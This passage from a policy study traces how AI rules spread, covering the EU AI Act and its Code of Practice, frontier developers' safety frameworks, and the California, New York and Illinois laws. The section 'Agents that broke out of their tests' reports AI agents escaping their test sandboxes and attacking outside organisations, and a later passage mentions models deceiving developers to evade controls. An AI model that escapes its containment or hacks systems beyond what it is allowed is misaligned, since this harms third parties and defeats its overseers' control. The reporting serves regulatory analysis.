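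Of the five routes by which a rule travels, this one is closest to control of supply. The gambling sites needed a way to collect dollars from Americans, and American banks and card networks provided it. Congress wrote the rule, the banks enforced it, and companies on other continents changed their business. The rule did not reach payments the banks failed to recognise. It also did not cover the remote bets on horse races allowed by the Interstate Horseracing Act, which had lost the United States its case at the WTO.

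Antigua was therefore more fully peripheral on gambling than the Cayman Islands were on company registers. Britain made concessions to the Cayman Islands, but the United States made none to Antigua, even though Antigua is a sovereign state with an international ruling in its favour.

### Which view holds up

Antigua is good evidence for Goldsmith and Wu, because a government gave orders to local intermediaries and foreign websites lost their customers. Goldsmith and Wu also use HavenCo as an example of governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks, but it is weaker evidence. Grimmelmann calls their account incomplete, which seems fair. HavenCo lost its cable connection because of a bankruptcy. A government could have ordered the mainland firms HavenCo depended on to drop it, but the company collapsed before any government had reason to try.

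A later essay from the Hoover Institution also supports Goldsmith and Wu's view, pointing out that states now demand local storage of data and that courts make companies take down material that breaks local law. But a large country can exert control through intermediaries much more easily than a small one. The United States could use banks that gambling sites everywhere needed, and Antigua had no company like that to give orders to.

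Johnson and Post's argument about legitimacy holds up better than their argument about feasibility. Antiguans had no vote in Congress, which kept restricting their industry even after an international tribunal ruled against the United States. But a haven beyond the reach of national law has a similar defect. Grimmelmann argues that if HavenCo had succeeded, no country could have chosen its own restrictive laws on gambling, privacy or copyright, however many of its citizens wanted them. HavenCo's customers didn't get the self-government that Johnson and Post had hoped for either, because the Bates family could change the rules whenever it liked.

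Goldsmith and Wu's reply holds only if the service keeps needing something on the mainland. A gambling site needs a payment for every bet, so a bank can cut it off at any time, and HavenCo needed a working cable every day. File-sharing between home computers, which spread in the same years, needed much less because users stored and passed on the files themselves. Seven years of copyright lawsuits did little to stop them. Open-weight AI models are more like those files than like a gambling site, because they need no continuing service from their maker.

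## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Antigua won its case against the United States but had no company through which to enforce the ruling. The European Union has more leverage over frontier AI developers. It hosts none of the leading ones, but they want to reach its roughly 450 million consumers. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes safety duties a condition of offering general-purpose models there.

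### What the Act requires

The duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company in San Francisco has to comply if it sells access to customers in Lyon, but not if it offers its model to nobody in the EU.

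The Act goes further for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and covers foreign providers if people in the EU use the output. Slaughter and May point out that a single image made in India and shared on European social media could bring the provider within the law. The Commission, the EU's executive, has since advised that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself, but has not said how a provider would prove that use was unforeseeable.

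Every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of that part of the Act:

1. Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, with the results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. Tell companies that build products on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to use it properly and meet their own duties.
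3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have opted out of having their work used.
4. Publish a summary of the training material, using the AI Office's template.

The first two do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft.

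The lower threshold still misses Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took a little over half that many operations. Slaughter and May describe a related gap for small "student" models trained on the outputs of a large "teacher". Under the Commission's guidelines, the operations used to train the teacher do not count towards the student's total. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so it could close the gap case by case if it noticed the model in time.

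### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how much testing is enough. Much of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and others. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

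The safety chapter requires a company to write a framework for managing risks, evaluate each model before release, send the AI Office a report on it, and report incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity. The company must examine four risks in particular: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, hacking, and harmful manipulation. It estimates each risk and compares the estimate with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before going ahead. The company therefore writes part of the rule itself, because the Code requires limits but largely leaves the company to decide where to set them.

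In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign and is still not on the list, nor are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 names on the first day, so the list has become shorter, but the largest companies have stayed.

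Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) stresses that Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it must design its own evidence and hope that the AI Office accepts it. Slaughter and May note that, by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that in many areas it seems to ask for more than the Act does. They also describe providers as under pressure to sign because the AI Office wants them to and their competitors have signed.

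Signatories get a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. This gives the American signatories at least a chance to get the EU to adjust to them. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but no seat.

### A worked example

Whether any of this reaches people outside Europe depends on what a company does in its other markets. Suppose a developer makes an annual profit of €400 million in the EU before compliance costs (all figures here are invented).

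In the first case, the EU asks only for documents, which cost €20 million a year to prepare. Publishing them everywhere would cost another €5 million, mostly because competitors would learn from them, while keeping them to Europe would cost €1 million.

In the second case, the EU requires a change to the model itself, such as training it to refuse a class of dangerous requests. The change costs €40 million. If everyone gets the changed model, the developer loses €30 million from customers outside the EU who preferred the old one. If only Europeans get it, the developer has to test, run and update two models, which costs an extra €120 million.

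| Choice | Cost when the rule concerns documents | Cost when the rule changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| One standard worldwide | €25 million | €70 million |
| Separate European version | €21 million | €160 million |
| Leave the EU | €400 million | €400 million |

The developer files the documents the EU requires only in Europe, but it releases the model it changed for the EU everywhere. If its EU profit were €50 million instead of €400 million, it would still file the documents, but it would leave the EU rather than change the model. Once it has decided to stay, its EU profit no longer affects whether it offers one model or two. That choice depends on whether a second model would cost more than losing the customers elsewhere who dislike the change. If losing those customers would cost €150 million, the developer would pay for two models.

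A developer could also delay its European launch, which would cost less than leaving the market. A three-month delay would cost this developer a quarter of its annual profit there, or €100 million. That is more than the cost of changing the model, but a company that cannot finish its tests by launch day may have no better choice.

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, but the known cases are weak evidence about the AI Act. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after opening it in some 180 other countries. The delay followed questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable. It objected mainly to data-protection law and how that law applied to training on Europeans' data. Both episodes predate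 the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a developer keeping a frontier model out of Europe because of those duties. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the Act could eventually prevent or delay some releases.

### The dispute over divisibility

The table's two columns correspond roughly to the two sides of the dispute between Joel Christoph and Iradukunda over how easily AI providers can vary their compliance by country. As Schwab and colleagues summarise it, Christoph's argument contrasts AI rules with the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data-protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, after which it made no economic sense to keep a weaker system running elsewhere. With AI, a provider can send full documentation to European customers and the legal minimum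 to everyone else at little extra cost. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, but the EU would have to specify any changes to those models early to influence them.

Iradukunda replies that the exception is already the norm for companies that signed the Code, because its safety measures all apply to the model and none apply to the products built around it. The Code therefore becomes those companies' worldwide baseline.

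Iradukunda is probably right about training but wrong to say "all". The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, which are hard to confine to one continent. They also include filtering requests and answers and giving access in stages, which a company can vary by customer, as Anthropic does when it sells one model as Fable and Mythos. If a developer can satisfy the AI Office with filters, it can switch them off for customers in Texas. It may not want to, because filters against biological weapons protect its reputation there too.

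Although *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) claims that compliance paperwork stays in Europe, it also argues that regulators elsewhere could use the documents if they were easy to reuse. A compliance team has to choose between preparing a package for Europe alone and preparing one that other regulators can read. If the AI Office prescribed a common summary listing the version tested, the access testers had and the hazards they covered, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could rely on it without ordering new tests. If the AI Office accepts free-form reports, every country will design its own template, and the team may end up preparing five packages. This mechanism would differ from Bradford's because the company could easily prepare separate paperwork for each jurisdiction but would choose not to. It also depends on regulators abroad wanting the documents.

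Evidence of what companies do is thin and mixed. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article that is mostly hopeful about the Act, acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology laws by making Europe-only versions of their products. But Slaughter and May write that running a different model for each region often takes an impractical amount of computing, and name Anthropic as a company that has already made a change worldwide to comply with EU rules.

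The change appears to be watermarking. Since August 2026 the Act has required providers of AI systems to mark generated content in a machine-detectable form. Anthropic announced a method for marking text that slightly shifts the model's word choices, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. Anthropic says readers can't notice the pattern. Many users objected that a labelling rule was changing what the model writes.

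Of all the evidence on the Act, this comes closest to showing that people outside Europe live under a European rule. But the rule is a duty on AI systems, separate from the general-purpose duties, and it may have spread for a reason other than the cost of a second model. The Act covers output used in the EU, and a provider cannot tell whether a paragraph written in Toronto will end up there, so the safe way to comply is to mark all output.

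Ben Crum doubts that there is a finished European standard to export. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) argues that AI's risks are too uncertain for one jurisdiction to settle the rules, and that the Act is therefore procedural and open-ended. Crum expects governments to watch one another's attempts and copy selectively, with the EU learning as much from others as they learn from it. This description fits the Code fairly well, since companies set their own limits under it. It fits less well with the duties to report incidents and publish a training summary, which are specific enough for a company to clearly comply with or violate.

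### Ninety-six companies

The most widely quoted figures on the Act's reach come from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of July 2026. The Foundation and UNESCO gathered the data from companies' public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The main finding was that 47 per cent of the firms citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, which the study presents as evidence of a Brussels effect.

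Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* sets out the steps behind that percentage. The study covered 2,973 companies, of which only 13 per cent, or about 386, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent, or about 205, cited the Act. And 47 per cent of the 205 is about 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. American firms made up 35 per cent of the 96, or about 34, and roughly half of those were in information technology. The study described the effect as "not yet broad-based".

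Even the 96 may not have changed their practices, since a company can mention a law in its annual report because its lawyers listed it as a risk. Hajdari reports that non-EU firms citing the Act did better than EU firms on basics such as board oversight, but a well-run company is likely to have both a board committee and a lawyer who knows about the Act. The study does not show whether the oversight or the mention of the Act came first.

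Many of the 96 are also legally bound by the Act. Hajdari opens the article by saying that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no obligation to follow it, but later explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. A firm based in Chicago may have customers in Milan, and if it does, its citation shows the reach of a law that applies to it directly. De facto diffusion would require the firm to follow the Act for its Chicago customers too, which the study did not measure. The study also provides little evidence about general-purpose models in particular, because most of its 2,973 companies presumably use AI that others built.

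### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that companies, above all large American technology companies, would be especially likely to apply the Act worldwide to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use in fields such as hiring, credit and healthcare. That forecast has not yet been tested. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law, moved them to a later fixed date, partly because the technical standards and guidance did not exist. Slaughter and May found that the standards were still missing in September, and that draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk had appeared only weeks before the original deadline.

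The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose AI. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026 as planned. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The year between the duties taking effect and enforcement starting showed how far companies comply when nobody can punish them. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that some companies, including signatories of the Code, responded to the duty to summarise their training material with a paragraph or two, far short of what the law demands. This duty had been in force for months without changing much. A summary takes little effort to write, but developers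 have reasons to keep the contents from rivals and copyright owners.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The EU AI Act Newsletter lists these powers. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of €50 billion, that would be €1.5 billion. (The 7 per cent that often appears in articles about the Act is for its most serious breaches, such as using AI in ways it bans outright.)

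Two accidents that summer created the first occasion to use the powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), the Commission was already in talks with both companies by 1 August.

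Both handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered evaluation by outsiders, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

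On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that officials wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

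The companies' best defence is probably the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Both break-outs happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover such testing. If they are right, the Commission can examine a model that Europeans can buy but has no authority over how an American laboratory handles it before its release, even if the model attacks a European company.

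People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg, however, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The rules give this some support, because signatories to the Code that sell a model in Europe must already evaluate it before release and report the results to the AI Office. It would be odd if the AI Office could read those results but could not ask whether the test had been safe to run. The defence also depends on timing, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. A provider can hardly rely on it when testing a model that its European customers already use.

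Politics may matter as much as the wording. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Crum describes the American government as identifying closely with its technology companies and pushing back against European sanctions on them. So far the Commission has obtained answers from two American companies about accidents in their laboratories. Both had published accounts of the accidents before the Commission formally asked, so their answers are only modest evidence of European power.

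## From company safety policies to American state law

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the EU's Code with what developers had published about their own practices. It found precedents at five or more companies for most of the draft's safety measures. California, New York and Illinois have also turned a company practice into law. They require large developers to publish how they will find and limit catastrophic risks, which began in 2023 as one company's voluntary policy.

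### A policy that rivals copied

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A developer would announce in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its existing safeguards, test for them as its models improved, and stop if better safeguards were not ready. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It hoped others would copy the approach, and Anthropic (2026) still writes that risk governance should be "exportable".

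OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

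These promises were not legally binding, but the deadline had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. They could have followed Anthropic's example at any time in the previous seventeen months but acted only after promising governments a date, so the example alone was probably not enough.

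METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published policies around the end of 2025. Ten of them were among the sixteen Seoul signatories. The other six signatories included Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), the only Chinese company of the sixteen.

The leading companies have since rewritten their policies. Anthropic's current version is 3.4, from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is 3.1, from April 2026. OpenAI still uses the version of its Preparedness Framework that it rewrote in April 2025. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements.

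### What they copied

All three companies identify abilities that could lead to severe harm, test for them, and prepare safeguards. Some of their thresholds are similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for AI that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has an equivalent tier for AI that could help "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Both companies have a higher threshold for models that could help experts develop new weapons.

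The documents also acknowledge their sources, which is better evidence of influence than similar wording, since both companies could have consulted the same biologists. OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites METR, Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's policy, and a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law. That law had adopted a practice from companies, and Google DeepMind was now citing a competitor's document written to comply with it.

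OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic's table of thresholds omits it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat manipulation as a risk category. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Harmful manipulation returned as a category in OpenAI's May 2026 document, which the company wrote partly to satisfy the EU's Code. But OpenAI did not restore the required tests. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

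### Weaker safeguards can spread too

Under the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

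Google DeepMind has a similar clause. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

Suppose three developers all block requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and one removes the block. The second then loosens its own block, reasoning that it prevents little harm now that a malicious user can get the same help elsewhere. With two lax rivals, the third has an even stronger argument for doing the same. Each decision may be defensible by itself, but together they remove most of the protection. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process by requiring OpenAI to stay stricter than its rival, but they set no minimum level of protection if the rival keeps getting laxer.

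In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change for a related reason, dropping its pledge to pause if safety lagged too far behind its models' abilities. One executive, quoted by Semafor, said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in its current policy that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". On that argument, the least careful frontier developer is the core, because its conduct changes everyone else's.

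Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

1. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clearly leads the field, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, and delay until it does.
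3. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means, roughly, a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI research so automated that progress doubles in speed. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the first two promises no longer concern a distant future. None of the three requires a delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, the situation Anthropic describes as its main worry. In other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

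The change was smaller than it looked. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy had already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, stresses that Anthropic did not reduce any safeguard already in place. The company added regular reports on its overall risk, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the right to demand outside review of them.

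Other revisions were narrower. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its main security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. In July 2026 it replaced its promise to show unredacted risk reports to every regular employee with a promise to show them to at least 200 people. Both changes may be sensible, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to approve them.

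Stricter practices can spread just as fast. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes both promises but points out that outside evaluators can only look and warn, and cannot stop anything. Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down. The leaders of the largest laboratories said none of them could do that alone.

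### How California made the practice a duty

California's legislature first passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach. It recommended more disclosure by companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

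The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) openly builds on company safety policies. Its legislative findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published safety frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

A large developer must now write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

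SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. It requires a company to describe its approach to outside assessment, for example, but the company could apparently comply by describing an approach that includes very little outside assessment. The main legal change is that the state can penalize a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. The company writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

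Companies also choose which promises go into the legally required document. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its framework for SB 53, and OpenAI also has two documents. This lets a company be more ambitious in its voluntary policy without making every promise legally enforceable. A company can still break the law by making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

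The law has nevertheless changed at least one important definition, moving OpenAI to a stricter test of severe harm than the one it had chosen for itself. OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's May 2026 document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

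One version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require them. Late amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

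### New York and Illinois copy the text

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. But New York's governor negotiated an amendment before signing the bill in December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendment replaced much of New York's text with California's. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

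The two states' laws are similar because New York reused California's text, not because each state responded separately to similar problems. California's findings begin with the claim that California is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". The amendment published by the New York State Senate (2026) uses the same words about New York, and keeps a reference to forecasting wildfires. Both texts also mention a "robust and transparent evidence environment", a phrase from the report by Bommasani and colleagues.

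Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using "the same core regulatory template". The version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, seems to borrow from both earlier laws. Like California's law, it requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires detail on how the company "handles" them. Its deadline for reporting accidents follows New York's, which is shorter than California's.

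| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the full duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
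| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would cost the same company $15 million.

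Illinois's audit is the largest addition, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. Under the Senate version, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass.

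New York added a developer-funded office within its financial regulator. Large developers must register with the office and disclose their main owners. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York can add to these duties without passing another statute.

The three laws share a narrow definition of an accident. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026 without physically hurting anyone. A break-in like that would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

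Reporting deadlines also depend on when a company notices an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. New York's 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred, so the shorter deadline would not have helped much during those two months.

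### The history of the 10²⁶ threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than that number of "integer or floating-point operations". President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By then, California legislators had copied the number into SB 1047, which was vetoed. SB 53 kept both the number and the phrase, and New York and Illinois took them from SB 53.

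Besides the computing threshold, New York's original bill required that the computing for a model cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState. The final version replaced this cost test with California's approach, which is based on the developer's revenue. A company that passes the computing threshold but has less than $500 million in annual revenue does not need a framework, but it still has to publish basic facts about its models and report critical incidents.

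The total includes both the original training run and any later training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 2 × 10²⁵ more to improve its reasoning. Neither stage passes the threshold on its own, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model.

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would still miss efficient models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition, but that will not change the law by itself.

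The laws apply regardless of where a developer is based. Crowell & Moring point out that they cover any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, which in effect includes every major frontier developer in the world. A Chinese company that wanted to sell a sufficiently large model in Chicago would have to comply. The threshold currently limits the laws' reach more than geography does.

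Federal policy has come to rely less on the computing threshold. The executive order of June 2026 on voluntary testing of frontier models contains no such threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover. But the main House draft of that month uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Congress and the states

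Congress could end the states' role at any time. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and SB 53 provides that it gives way to federal law. This resembles the 1865 rule for British colonies, with the important difference that Californians vote in congressional elections.

Attempts in Congress to block state AI laws failed in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and Congress did not pass the single federal standard Trump called for in November. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Illinois passed its law the following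 summer.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing state laws and overriding them.

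Much of the content would survive. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks, and state attorneys general could still enforce the rules. Fines could reach $1 million a day. But states would lose the power to set stricter rules. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

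By September, Senate negotiators were considering stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had not yet agreed on how much power the government would have or who should run the safety tests.

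In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the Senate proposal, the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Anthropic's bill would have required the government to show a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe before blocking a model. It would also have overridden some state laws, possibly including parts of those modeled on Anthropic's own voluntary policy. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

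House plans in November would instead have kept stronger state laws. Federal law would then set a minimum, and Illinois could keep its audits even if Congress did not require them. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

So far, California has influenced the text of American frontier AI law more than Congress has. If Congress passed the Obernolte–Trahan draft, many of California's rules would become national, but the state would lose its authority over frontier developers, and with it the power to change those rules.

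### Who wrote the rules and who adopted them

METR and Anthropic did the most to create the form of safety policy that other developers adopted. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions early and have since influenced others, including on how to respond to careless rivals. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere and G42 mainly took the form from them, and published their policies after the Seoul commitments set a deadline. They could choose their own thresholds, so Anthropic never controlled how strict their policies were. Anthropic's strictest idea, the promise to stop, was included in the Seoul text before Anthropic withdrew its own version.

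Companies have also begun to sign such texts on equal terms with governments. On 9 November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with six countries, among them France and Canada. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Seoul commitments had at least set companies a deadline, which is the best evidence that those commitments changed anyone's conduct.

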